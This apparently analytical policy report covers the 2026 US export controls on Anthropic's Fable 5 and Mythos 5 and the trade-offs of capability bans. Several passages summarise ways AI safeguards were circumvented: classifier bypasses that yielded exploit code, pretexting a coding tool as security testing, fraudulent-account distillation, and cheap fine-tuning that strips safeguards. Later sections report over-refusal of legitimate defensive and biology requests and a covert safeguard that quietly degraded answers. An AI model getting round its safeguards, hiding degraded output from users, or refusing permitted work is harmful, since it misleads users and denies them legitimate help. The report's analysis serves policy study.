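Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce who runs the Bureau, told enforcement staff not to apply the rule.

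The Commerce Department never completed the repeal. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found a year later that the rule was still legally in effect. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that the Bureau sent a replacement to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it on 13 March. As of June, the rule on model weights was not being enforced and had not been replaced.

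### Eighteen days in June

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary system for checking new models. Developers could show a model to the government up to 30 days before releasing it, and agencies had until August to work out the details. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, before the agencies had done so.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, Anthropic needed a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was, and faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed. The requirement would last until further notice.

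Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Commerce had sent such letters fairly often to stop chip sales to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls this one unprecedented in breadth because it covered all foreigners everywhere.

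Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers, including Americans, whom the order did not cover. Its other models stayed available. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June, allowing Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign employees. The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models.

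| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | A small number of Project Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 approved US companies and federal agencies |
| 1 July | The public, worldwide | Approved US organisations |

Bove (2026) gives the figure of more than 100 in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, published by Fortune. When the controls ended, some previous users of Mythos 5 did not regain access, and Anthropic was still working with the government on access for other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones.

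### Deemed exports

American law can treat technology as exported even if it never leaves the country. Under Bureau of Industry and Security regulations, anyone in the United States who releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person has made a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, showing controlled source code to a Canadian engineer working in San Francisco on a temporary visa counts as exporting it to Canada. The cryptography controls of the 1990s applied the same principle.

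According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, the rule does not apply to US citizens, green card holders, or people with protected status as refugees or asylum holders. It applies to other foreigners, such as students, tourists and engineers on work visas.

Lutnick's letter explicitly covered deemed exports, so Anthropic needed a licence before the Canadian engineer could use a model that she might have helped to build. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (January 2025) had avoided this problem by exempting deemed exports to permanent regular employees of American and allied companies.

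In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that a ban on foreign nationals bars most engineers at American AI companies from using their companies' best models. They point out that up to 70% of the technical staff at leading labs are foreign-born. But many people born abroad are now citizens or green card holders, whom the rule does not count as foreign. The share of staff affected must have been smaller than 70%, though perhaps still large enough to disrupt the labs' work.

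Other companies had a similar problem. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised businesses to check whether foreign employees could reach the models indirectly, for example through a coding tool that automatically sent requests to Fable 5.

### Is using a model an export?

Someone who sends a question to Fable 5 receives an answer but never sees the weights or source code. The January 2025 rule controlled only weights, so it did not cover this kind of use. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on whether answering a question "releases" the model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the Bureau advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. A bill before Congress would give the Bureau power over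 remote access, which suggests its supporters think the Bureau lacks that power now.

The government could reply that access lets a rival copy part of the model through distillation, which means sending a model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review compares this to reconstructing a program's source code from its object code, which is laborious but possible. Yet the deemed-export rule does not cover object code. Giving access to employees who handle the weights themselves, however, probably is a release.

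Lutnick also cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but applied the restriction to the whole world. Soon after the order, Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the legal authority was plausible and the facts were unclear. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order and argued in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later.

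### The Amazon report

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's Glasswing partners. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards with prompts that led it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the evening of the order, described the vulnerabilities as minor and previously known. It did not mention the exploit code, which Anthropic disclosed on 30 June.

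Anthropic then gave the same tasks to less capable models and reported that many of them, including the open-weight Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the exploit produced the same demonstration as Fable 5. On this account, the order did not keep the reported abilities from anyone, since an attacker could get them by downloading a free model.

Anthropic is an interested party, since it wanted its models back on sale and had recently filed confidentially for a stock market listing. Its comparison also covered only the tasks in Amazon's report, so it does not show what the technique could have gotten Fable 5 to do on harder targets. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better at hacking than any other model.

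Government officials described a much more serious failure. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, which relies largely on unnamed officials, reports that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos.

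Other evidence favours Anthropic's version but is thin. According to flyingpenguin's *Fable Export Control Is Bully Economics*, a blog post that strongly opposes the order, Katie Moussouris, apparently the only person outside the agencies who had read the report, called the order misguided. Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, found both the original and improved safeguards extraordinarily strong, but this would be better evidence if it came directly from CAISI.

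### The government's reasons

Lutnick cited laws in the letter but did not explain what the danger was. On 18 June, four House members from both parties asked him for the evidence. They also asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

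Kessler gave the fullest public explanation at a House hearing in July, where he testified that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). He would not confirm or deny a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was CAISI's job. The State, Defense and Energy departments, which formally review licence applications, had not formally reviewed the order, and Kessler said the law did not require it.

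Unnamed officials put more emphasis on Anthropic's behaviour. One told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem had led to the controls. Others said the government had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the new executive order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an official's complaint, first reported by Axios, that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

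A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that officials had asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes without giving details of the problem, and that the company had never refused to fix anything. Both sets of sources had reputations to protect. They broadly agree that officials asked Anthropic to hold back or withdraw the model before sending the letter, but disagree about whether officials had told Anthropic enough for it to act.

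If the order was a response to a dangerous model, its justification depends on how much the bypass unlocked, but a minor bypass would have been enough if officials mainly wanted to make an uncooperative company cooperate. Just Security reports speculation that the government singled Anthropic out, because the Pentagon had already designated it a supply-chain risk in February. Kessler's testimony does not settle which explanation is right, because he did not describe what the evaluation found.

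### What ended the controls

Anthropic trained a new version of Fable 5's safety classifier and reports that it blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The new version also blocks more harmless requests, which affects programmers now that the model is available again.

The 99% figure covers one known technique, which Anthropic had trained the classifier to catch. It does not measure how well Fable 5 would resist a new one.

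The company also promised to give government testers early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It would promptly report significant bypasses and share its fixes so that officials could test them. It also promised staff and computing power for joint research.

With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic began drafting a common way to score the severity of a bypass. The proposal has four criteria:

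- how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how much skill and effort it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would score very low on the first criterion. Officials who believed that it had unlocked the model's full hacking abilities would have scored it high on the first two. With a shared scale, both sides would have seen which facts they needed to check, though the scale would not have resolved their disagreement.

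Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick's announcement, in which he attributed the withdrawal to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. "Diversion" means a product ends up with someone who should not have it. The wording suggests that the changes had reduced the risk, but Lutnick did not say how much each one mattered. The lawsuit, the questions from Congress and the complaints of American customers may also have influenced the decision.

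In the second letter, Lutnick had reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed. At the July hearing, Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the executive order. The order calls that path voluntary, but companies that saw Anthropic lose its best models for more than two weeks may not feel free to decline.

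According to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026), a report for The Daily Signal, officials previewed the review framework to companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI at a meeting on 4 August. The framework exempted open-weight models for the time being, as the January 2025 rule had, though officials were considering whether to include them.

### The response abroad

On 13 June, the day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as open weights under a licence that lets anyone use and alter it. It advertised the model as free of borders. A day later the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana offered its Fugu Ultra model as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser write that all three announcements were responses to American policy.

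That may be true of the advertising, and Sakana's slogan plainly refers to export controls, but it cannot be true of the models themselves. Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic early on Saturday morning, Beijing time, and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 that day. Training a large model takes far longer than a day, so the company must have had it nearly ready. The order might have changed the release date by a few days, or only the wording of the announcement, but Graylin and Rosenwasser offer no evidence from inside Z.ai or the Rio government about either.

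Demand for Chinese models was also rising long before the June 2026 order. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, Chinese open-weight models had under 2% of the traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among the top models by 2026. The 61% figure probably overstates their share of the wider market, because OpenRouter's customers readily switch between models. But the order cannot have caused a trend that began in 2024. Price, quality and the freedom to run a model on one's own machines are more likely explanations.

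The order did give foreign buyers a new reason to worry. A European bank might have thought it unlikely that Washington would cut off an American chatbot overnight, but after 12 June it had an example. CEPA reports that the order angered Europeans and hurt people defending computer systems, while Chinese competitors gained ground. Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers to use open-weight models so that they could control their own fate, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser.

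They believe that the lost trust will be hard to repair, which is plausible, because the government lifted the controls but kept the power to impose them again. But they do not measure the loss, which would require figures on how many of Fable 5's foreign customers moved to other suppliers after 12 June and how many came back in July.

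## When does a capability ban hold, and when do people get round it?

When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June 2026, it stopped anyone who was using the model to break into networks, along with everyone who was using it to fix a web page. A ban is worth having if the harm it prevents outweighs the useful work it stops. That depends on how well it separates harmful uses from useful ones, and on how many of the people it blocks can get the same capability elsewhere.

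### Weighing misuse against use

Anderljung and Hazell offer a formula for this trade-off, which multiplies two ratios. The value ratio compares the total harm of misuse with the total benefit of legitimate use:

value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

The targetedness ratio compares how hard a measure hits each of them:

targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught) × (average effect on a caught misuse ÷ average effect on a caught use)

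The product is the harm prevented divided by the value lost, so a result above 1 favours acting. Anderljung and Hazell's description of their equation turns the fraction upside down. It divides the percentage fall in the value of use by the percentage fall in harm, which would give a badly aimed measure the higher score. Only the equation fits the rest of their argument, in which a better-aimed measure has the stronger case.

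Suppose people use a hypothetical model 10 million times for legitimate purposes and 10,000 times for harmful ones, and each misuse does 500 times as much harm as a legitimate use does good. The value ratio is (10,000 ÷ 10,000,000) × 500 = 0.5. Withdrawing the model ends all use, so withdrawal has a targetedness of 1 and a score of 0.5, meaning it destroys twice as much value as the harm it prevents. A filter that stops 95% of the misuse and 2% of the legitimate use has a targetedness of 95 ÷ 2 = 47.5 and a score of 23.75.

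Withdrawing a system is easier to justify when it has almost no legitimate use. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of DeepNude, a nudification app. Its harm is so large relative to its legitimate value that even complete withdrawal is justified.

Averages can also hide a rare disaster. If one of the 10,000 misuses did 20 million times as much harm as an ordinary use does good, it would raise the value ratio from 0.5 to 2.5, and withdrawing the model would be justified. Nobody can count such events in advance, so for the worst harms, deciding whether to withdraw a model is largely guesswork. Data are scarce even for common harms, and Anderljung and Hazell list real estimates of the trade-off as work still to do.

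### When blocked users switch

Someone refused by one provider may switch to another tool. The formula can account for this in the average effect, because a measure does nothing to a misuser who carries on with another tool. If 60% of the blocked misusers find an equally good one, withdrawal scores 0.2 and the filter 9.5.

Lawful users also look for substitutes, and each one who finds an equally good tool reduces the value lost to the ban. In the table, each legitimate use has a value of one unit, and the net gain is the harm prevented minus the value lost.

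| Who finds an equal substitute | Withdrawal scores | Filter scores | Net gain from the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.5 | 23.75 | 4.55 million |
| 60% of blocked misusers | 0.2 | 9.5 | 1.70 million |
| 60% of blocked misusers and 60% of blocked lawful users | 0.5 | 23.75 | 1.82 million |
| 60% of blocked misusers and 90% of blocked lawful users | 2 | 95 | 1.88 million |

If both groups switch at the same rate, the scores return to their original values, even though the filter prevents only 40% as much harm as before. A filter scoring 95 can therefore do less good than one scoring 23.75, because the ratio measures efficiency rather than total benefit. If 99% of each group switched, the filter would still score 23.75, but its net gain would be only 45,500. If building and running it cost the equivalent of 100,000 legitimate uses, it would then do more harm than good.

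Users switching to other suppliers can even justify withdrawing a capability. If 60% of misusers switch, withdrawal breaks even once 80% of lawful users have an equal alternative. This could happen if all the remaining suppliers screened their customers, since honest users would pass the checks and attackers would often fail them.

An unscreened open-weight alternative is more likely to favour attackers than honest users, because attackers can put up with a clumsy tool and need no contract or security certificate. Many honest programmers could switch as well. In the developer survey behind Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones and 50% used both, so about 70% of those who used closed models also used open ones. But open models were put into service for real customers 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which Mozilla blames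 on poor tooling rather than poor models.

### Six conditions

A ban works best when few misusers can switch and few lawful users lose anything. Six conditions make this more likely:

- There are few suppliers, so officials can watch them all.
- Production is expensive, so newcomers cannot quickly replace a supplier that obeys.
- Production needs a physical input, which officials can count, seal and stop at a border.
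- No substitute works equally well for the harmful purpose.
- The capability has little lawful use, so a ban costs honest people little.
- The main producing countries agree, so a customer refused by one cannot buy from another.

A ban, or even the threat of one, can weaken itself by pushing people to develop their own alternatives. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny the service afterwards. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the possibility of denial pushed Europe to build Galileo, Russia to revive GLONASS and China to build BeiDou, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) cites a study of American export controls on China from 2007, which found that the controls reduced imports of the controlled goods in the short term, but that the affected Chinese firms and their suppliers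 then spent more on research and filed more patents in the same technologies.

### Six technologies

| Technology | Suppliers and cost | Physical input | Substitute for misusers | Lawful use | Agreement among states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption in the 1990s | Hundreds of products, cheap to write | None | Foreign and free programs | Very large | Partial |
| Enriched uranium | Few producers, very costly | Uranium and centrifuges | Plutonium, also under controls | Reactor fuel | Nearly worldwide |
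| Chemical weapon precursors | Many producers | The chemicals | Sometimes another chemical | Large | Nearly worldwide |
| Nudification systems | Many sites, cheap to run | None | Open-weight image models | Very little | Patchy |
| Gated frontier models | A few companies, very costly | Chips and electricity | Open models some months behind | Very large | None |
| Published open-weight models | Costly to train, almost free to copy | Chips to run them | Another copy | Very large | None |

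Enriched uranium comes closest to meeting all six conditions. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency keeps accounts of all the nuclear material in a country, monitors it with seals and cameras, and sends inspectors on a schedule that depends on the type of facility and how much material it handles. This system rests on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology and a promise by the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament.

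Uranium also has a large lawful use, but inspectors can distinguish it from weapons use by measuring enrichment. Power reactors generally run on uranium enriched to about 5% or less, and weapons typically use about 90%. No comparable number separates a model that repairs software from one that attacks it. Even though enrichment can be measured, India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested nuclear weapons.

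Chemical precursors have more suppliers and more everyday uses, so the controls are looser. Anderljung and Hazell note that export rules linked to the Chemical Weapons Convention mainly restrict the chemicals, not information about how poisonous they are. The treaty treats some substances used in the last step of production as weapons themselves. Because the controls act on materials, they still work when the knowledge is freely available, as it was to MegaSyn's makers, who needed only public data and software.

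Nudification systems meet only one of the conditions for a ban to hold, which is that they have little lawful use. Most of the biggest sites were still online on the day the EU's ban took effect. The formula still supports the ban, because a measure that barely burdens honest people is worthwhile even if it stops only a small share of the abuse. Evasion of this ban is a reason to enforce it more rather than repeal it.

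Bans are easier to enforce on gated frontier models, because they have few suppliers and need scarce chips, and a provider can withdraw one within hours, as Anthropic did in June. But people can still get round the controls. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators misused Anthropic's coding tool by presenting their work as defensive security testing, then targeted about thirty organisations and broke into a few. Anthropic could still detect the campaign because the model ran on its servers.

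Rivals can also copy part of a gated model's ability through distillation. According to Stout, Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Each account averaged about 670 exchanges, few enough to pass as a busy customer. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic made distillation harder in October 2026 by stopping users from altering the model's side of a conversation history.

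### Where the comparison with encryption fails

An encryption algorithm is a short set of instructions. Bernstein's Snuffle filled less than four printed pages, and a competent programmer abroad could write an equivalent from a textbook. By contrast, nobody can rebuild Fable 5 from a description of it. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that a training programme for a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 and that one model may cost $1 billion to $3 billion by late 2027. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips, a normal size for this work, requires $3 billion to $5 billion of capital and up to 180 megawatts of electricity. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier models.

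The companies that make these models also run most of them. Anthropic could switch off its models for every customer at once, while Netscape had no way to remove encryption from software already on its customers' computers. The 1990s encryption controls are therefore little evidence of whether a government can control access to a closed model.

A sound 128-bit cipher from 1999 still defeats anyone who tries every key, so a foreigner who obtained one had everything the export controls aimed to withhold. With hacking, a delay can help defenders, because an attacker with last summer's best model may face defenders who have this winter's. Other harms are more like encryption. A toxin stays just as poisonous when newer models exist, so if an open model could guide an amateur through making one, a delay would only have postponed the harm.

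High training costs do not keep a given level of ability out of reach for long. Better algorithms alone halve the computing needed to reach a given performance about every eight months, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Over three years, the computing needed falls by a factor of about 23. A model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 could cost less than ten million in 2026.

Published weights can spread as a cipher does, and Gomes argues that they resemble encryption more than centrifuges. They still differ from encryption in the machine needed to run them. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would fill 2.8 terabytes at one byte each, far too much for a home computer. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below the top model, and the best that fits on one server scored 10 points below. An attacker can rent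 a large server, but the rental company can ask who the customer is. Sellers of floppy disks had no similar way to check who was using a cipher.

### How far behind are open models?

The value of restricting access to a model depends on how soon an open model matches it. For each major open model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the time between the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score and the day the open model's weights came out. The scores come from an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

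| Open-weight model | Days behind when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

The gap between open models and the leader widens until the next open release. By 3 December 2026, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, with a score of 337 against 368. The best American open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind with a score of 323.

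Other methods give somewhat longer delays. The research institute Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its own index; its earlier estimate was three. Mozilla calculates a delay of about 4.4 months from the length of tasks models can finish, with the best closed model handling tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open one. *How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The private figure may be closer to the difference users notice, because developers can practise on public tests, or the questions may have been in their models' training data.

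All these figures are measured from a closed model's public release. Laboratories often have stronger unreleased models, as Raschka points out, so their staff and selected partners may have a longer lead.

Going by Raschka's dates, the June order could have kept Fable 5's level of general ability from foreign users for five months at most, even if Washington had never lifted it. Fable 5 appeared on 9 June, and by 4 November, 148 days later, anyone could download K3.1 Pro, which scored higher.

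Hacking ability may take longer to spread. Woodward and Rogoyski summarise the July test of Kimi K3 by British and American government testers, which included 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for the best earlier open model. But it never reached the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, which the best closed models achieved on about 20 of the 41. The gap can narrow quickly, though. About three months later, K3.1 Pro did far better than K3 on Moonshot's own exploit test.

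Open models are also now widely used. Mozilla reports that eight of the ten models that handled the most text on OpenRouter in August 2026 were open-weight, and that Chinese companies had built seven of them. That month DeepSeek also overtook Google, which had received the most requests for 51 weeks. Closed models still lead on difficult work. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, writes that closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open ones "in a state of perpetual catch-up".

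### What a few months are worth to defenders

A head start helps defenders only if their repairs reach users in time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an experiment from October 2026 with GLM 5.3, an open model from Z.ai. Firefox's developers had published the code of some security fixes but had not yet sent the update to users. GLM 5.3 used those fixes to produce working one-click exploits for six releases of the unrepaired browser. Publishing a fix thus shows attackers where the vulnerability is, and they can now use an open model to exploit it before the update arrives.

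The speed of repair therefore matters at least as much as the length of the lead. Suppose defenders keep repairing half of the remaining flaws in a fixed period, and gain access to a strong model as long before attackers as K3.1 Pro or Ergo trailed on 3 December:

| Time to repair half of the remaining flaws | Repaired with a 93-day lead | Repaired with a 177-day lead |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 88% | 98% |
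| 60 days | 66% | 87% |
| 180 days | 30% | 49% |

The repair times are invented, but the pattern holds for any set of them. An organisation that takes 180 days to make repairs gains more from cutting that to 60 than from almost doubling its lead. A browser maker with automatic updates may be near the top of the table, while a hospital with old equipment may be below the bottom row.

Attackers can do much of their useful work without a frontier model. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the AI-run attacks seen so far exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and services left exposed to the internet.

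### Should governments restrict open weights?

Gomes accepts that restrictions can reduce real risks from extreme capabilities, but argues that without supervised alternatives they mostly make the danger harder to see, as people switch to unapproved tools, rely more on foreign cloud companies, or turn to suppliers outside Western rules. In the invented case, a ban increases total harm if 60% of blocked misusers move and each of their misuses does more than 1.67 times as much harm as before because no provider can detect it.

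The evidence for this displacement is weaker than the argument for it. Gomes cites a survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools, and a US case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Both show people evading rules, but neither measures any change in harm, and most of the employees were presumably trying to get their work done.

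Gomes also points out that closed models have a similar weakness. In one experiment, researchers stripped the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten examples through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, for less than $0.20. OpenAI could respond by inspecting the examples or closing the service, but nobody can do either for weights that someone has already downloaded.

Gomes would instead put controls into AI chips, which are physical objects made by very few companies. The chips would record large training runs, tie the most capable models to approved machines and report to an overseer at intervals. Models would then depend on a physical input that can be controlled, as uranium can. But older chips would stay in use for years, and Gomes warns that governments could use the same mechanism to watch researchers or shut down rivals.

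Most people who want tighter controls also stop short of a ban. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and says the company has never asked for a ban. Amodei also wants mandatory safety testing before release for every model, open or closed, according to the news report *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026). The heads of Nvidia and Microsoft signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open models. Each side has a commercial interest, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells the chips that open ones run on.

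Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* proposes assessing each new model by what it adds to those already available, and for whom. A government with its own strong models might gain nothing from a release that gave a small terrorist group a great deal. Low-risk models would stay open to all, while one that could help design a biological weapon might go only to vetted researchers. Anderljung and Hazell make a similar case about toxin-predicting models. They accept that determined people could train their own, but think reducing the number who can is worthwhile.

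This approach targets the small class of harms with the highest value ratio, and it acts before anyone can copy the weights. It depends on tests that can recognise a dangerous model before release, and on rules in every country where developers publish strong models. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists four leading open releases between February and August 2026, Kimi K3 and three versions of GLM, all Chinese. An American testing rule would not have applied to their developers in China.

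In July, the US government considered banning American companies from using Chinese open models. By mid-October it had neither done so nor put the models' developers on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to named companies. Stout explains that a listing would not stop an American from downloading a free model file. Freely published software mostly falls outside the export rules, and the emergency powers law, which a president might use instead, exempts informational materials.

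A ban on companies would also be poorly targeted. Suppose 90% of lawful users obeyed it but only 5% of misusers did. Its targetedness would be 5 ÷ 90, or about 0.06. The ban would then be worth having only if each misuse did enough harm to push the value ratio above 18.

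## Who bears the costs of each approach today?

Capability restrictions barely affect most people, but they heavily burden people whose legitimate work resembles misuse. Provenance marks are a small burden for nearly everyone and a large one for a few people. The table lists the main burdens on each group.

| Group | Cost of capability restrictions | Cost of provenance controls |
|---|---|---|
| Victims of misuse | Suffer whatever gets past the restriction | Suffer every harm that doesn't depend on deception |
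| Ordinary users | Lose some harmless answers | Risk suspicion for minor uses of AI |
| Security and biology researchers | Lose help with their main work or go through vetting | Little |
| Foreign users and staff | Wait longer for the best models and may lose access overnight | Get marks that another region's law requires |
| Small and open-source developers | Often lack the paperwork for fuller access | Must mark output under EU law, however few users they have |
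| Journalists and their sources | Leave a record of their requests with the provider | May reveal their identity through a file's metadata |
| Platforms | Remove what the restrictions miss | Find marks, label posts and handle mistakes |
| Large providers | Pay for safeguards and lose frustrated customers | Pay little for marking, but may face a backlash |

### Legitimate requests refused

Cybersecurity defenders have to talk about attacks, so their requests often look like an attacker's. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems from professional attackers. Every request served a defensive purpose, yet the language models refused 12.2% of them. They refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system (closing off ways to break in), 34.3% of those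 about analysing malware, and none about reading logs.

Models refused 21.8% of the requests in which students said they were authorised and 11.6% of the rest. Part of that gap could arise because students mainly claimed authorisation when asking for something sensitive. But when the researchers removed the statements and kept the tasks the same, refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, so the statements themselves caused some of the refusals. The models may have learned to treat the claim as a trick because attackers also make it.

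The three models in this study date from 2024, so its rates don't describe today's models. The rates also count vague answers as well as outright refusals. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 leading models the same 141 biology research prompts in May 2026, and refusal rates still ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

A model that refuses more is not necessarily better at telling dangerous prompts from harmless ones. Weidener and colleagues wrote their prompts in groups of three that set the same task for a harmless, a borderline and a dual-use subject. They then scored each model with Youden's J, the share of risky prompts it refuses minus the share of harmless ones. A model that refuses everything scores 0, as does one that refuses nothing. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, though it ranked only seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions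 without getting any better at catching dual-use prompts. On this test, that model's extra refusals seem to have burdened biologists without improving safety.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026). The company deliberately blocked too much because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In effect, biologists went without the model's help so that everyone else could use it sooner.

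By August a retrained classifier had cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. People can now ask Fable 5 about symptoms or lab results, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model. Anthropic concedes that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research. Some overlap between legitimate and dangerous questions is unavoidable. For example, scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, so their questions can match those of someone who wants to use the pathogen as a weapon.

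The burden on programmers has also eased somewhat. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of its coding tool can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session than with Fable 5. One reason is that the newer model is allowed to look for vulnerabilities, though still not to write exploits for them. Anthropic reports both improvements only as relative changes, without the starting rates.

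Users can at least see these blocks. At launch, Fable 5 had another safeguard that made the model less effective without telling the user, according to Anthropic's description quoted on a programmer's blog (Willison, 2026). It was aimed at people using Claude to build competing models. Anthropic estimated that it would affect only about 0.03% of traffic, but a customer caught by mistake had no reason to complain, because the answer just looked poor. The safeguard protected Anthropic's business as well as the public, so its costs were harder to justify by pointing to victims.

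Small companies that run an open-weight model have to add their own protection, and cheap protection can block safe requests. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) tested several add-on defences on prompts that sound risky but are safe. With one of them, Google's open model Gemma refused more than half of these prompts. The defence that refused the fewest safe prompts was less effective at stopping harmful ones.

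### What vetting asks of applicants

Security researchers can avoid many of these blocks by proving who they are. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out what applicants need for each of its three levels of access:

| Level | What it allows | Who can apply | Main requirements | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Proof of identity, a description of the work, secure logins | Two days |
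| Red Team Access | Writing exploits, authorised test attacks | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Background checks, company-controlled devices, evidence of security work | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Test attacks on systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Stricter device controls, authority to test such systems | None |

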